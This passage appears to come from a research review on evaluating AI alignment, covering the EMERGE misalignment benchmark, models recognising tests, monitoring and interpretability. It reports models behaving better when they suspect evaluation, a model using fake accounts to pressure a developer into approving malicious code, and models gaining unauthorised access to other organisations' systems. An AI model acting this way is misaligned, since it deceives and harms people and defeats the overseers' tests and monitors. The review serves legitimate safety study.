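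There is some evidence that fine-tuning can reduce a model's reliance on misleading cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images on examples containing such cues. As they added more kinds of cue, the models became more accurate on kinds that were not in the training set but less accurate on ordinary pictures, perhaps because they had learned new shortcuts. Training on values might have a similar effect if a model that has seen many moral dilemmas starts to look for them in ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe.

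The training data needs to vary in both content and form. If the honest answers in a dataset are all long and formal, the data leaves open whether the model should be honest in a short, casual conversation. Methods that predict how training on one value affects others might help developers identify some of the values a proposed dataset would leave untouched, but at their present accuracy they would miss many.

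More examples would not expose a model that behaves well only to avoid correction. A model trained on staged dilemmas could also learn to behave well only in situations that look staged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the kind of dilemma it was trained on than elsewhere.

### One score for many kinds of misbehaviour

A check before release may also miss a difference because it combines many kinds of behaviour into one number. Domingues and colleagues built the EMERGE benchmark to measure this and used it to compare eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. It has 3,202 test items covering abusive content, hostility to humanity, chemical and biological weapons and similar threats, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up facts and flattery. They removed items on the subject of the fine-tuning data, so a model trained on bad medical advice could not score as broadly misaligned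 just for giving more of it. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

The usual misalignment rate, from the eight standard questions, was a fairly good indicator of how much a model had changed overall, correlating at 0.84 with the average change across the eight kinds of behaviour. It was a much worse indicator of which behaviours had changed. Of the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. In those pairs, the largest difference was most often in deception (63%), followed by discrimination (21%). The rate accounted for 79% of the variation in hostility to humanity but only 28% of the variation in deception, which is probably the behaviour a safety team would least want to miss.

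Some of these differences look bigger than they are, because each shift is a share of the points a model had left to gain, and the models already scored between 46% and 70% for deception before fine-tuning. For a model that starts at 60%, a shift of 0.425 is a rise of only 17 points, or 42.5% of the remaining 40. Part of the change in Ministral-3-14B may also come from lost ability, since its scores on ordinary tasks fell by almost seven points.

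The most reassuring result is equally uncertain. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the newest models, hardly changed, with an average shift of 0.001. But it has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left some of the weights in 48 of its 64 layers untrained. Training all of the weights on the same data might have changed the model more.

Separate scores help only with behaviours that somebody has thought to measure. EMERGE has no score for seeking power or resisting shutdown, for example, so two models with the same profile could still differ in these. It is designed so that others can add behaviours, which makes it more useful as a growing list of known problems than as proof that a model has none.

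### When a model recognises the test

Unlike an image classifier, a language model might behave better in a stress test if it can work out that someone is testing it. UK AISI, a government institute that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

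A clean test result establishes less if the model suspected it was being tested, even though it may have behaved the same way without the suspicion. Suppose a model shows no misconduct in 1,000 test conversations. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, developers can be 95% confident that the rate of misconduct in such conversations is below about 0.3%. But if suspicion might make a difference, and the model was suspicious in 960 of the conversations, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it isn't. Forty clean conversations are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. If the model were suspicious equally often, it would take 25,000 clean conversations to bring that limit back down to 0.3%, and even then the ones without suspicion might be unusually easy cases. Measuring suspicion by reading a model's written reasoning also misses any suspicion the model does not write down.

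During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. The good behaviour is consistent with both explanations, so more results of the same kind cannot settle the disagreement.

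A model can also do harm when it has been told it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Behaviour in a supposed simulation is therefore worth checking, whatever it implies about behaviour elsewhere. Searches of old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious.

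In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere has gone unnoticed. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. The distinction matters if models have many loosely connected dispositions instead of a single goal. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

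METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it assesses the company's argument without newly testing its models. If the assessment is right, the current low risk is little evidence that the models learned the intended values, and the main reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

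Developers could fall back on monitoring models in use, typically by having another AI model review an agent's actions and written reasoning. This would at least provide evidence from real situations. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

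### What looking inside a model can add

Two models that behave alike in every test but differently in some later situation must have different weights. Researchers could in principle use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to find that difference before the situation arises.

Teney and colleagues trained three models to answer questions about photographs, then used a technique that highlights the parts of a picture that most influence an answer. When asked whether a man standing to the right of a hammer was wearing glasses, all three models incorrectly answered yes. The highlighted regions were different for each model, so the models had reached the same answer from different evidence. A person who sees these regions can reject a model that relies on the wrong part of the picture, but only if they know which part it should have used. The highlighting also does not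 show what information the model took from a region.

The equivalent of looking in the wrong place is much harder to define for values. The persona features in GPT-4o are the most encouraging result so far. But the CoinRun agent's critic was a poor guide to what the agent did, and removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

An imperfect tool can still be useful if its error rates are known. Suppose developers estimate a 10% chance that a model has a hidden unintended goal, and their tool detects such goals 60% of the time and raises a false alarm for 5% of models without one. An alarm would raise the estimate to about 57%, which is a reason to delay release. A clean result would lower it only to about 4.5%. To measure the error rates, researchers need models whose hidden goals they already know, usually because they trained the goals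 in deliberately. The rates may differ for goals that arise by accident.

Interpretability might also help with test recognition. If researchers could find the internal activity that represents a suspicion of being tested, they could reduce it and see whether the model's behaviour got worse, much as Wang and colleagues did with the persona features. Worse behaviour would be strong evidence that ordinary test results had been too favourable, provided the intervention did not also make the model worse at unrelated tasks. If the behaviour stayed the same, researchers would still have to show that they had found the right activity and reduced it enough.
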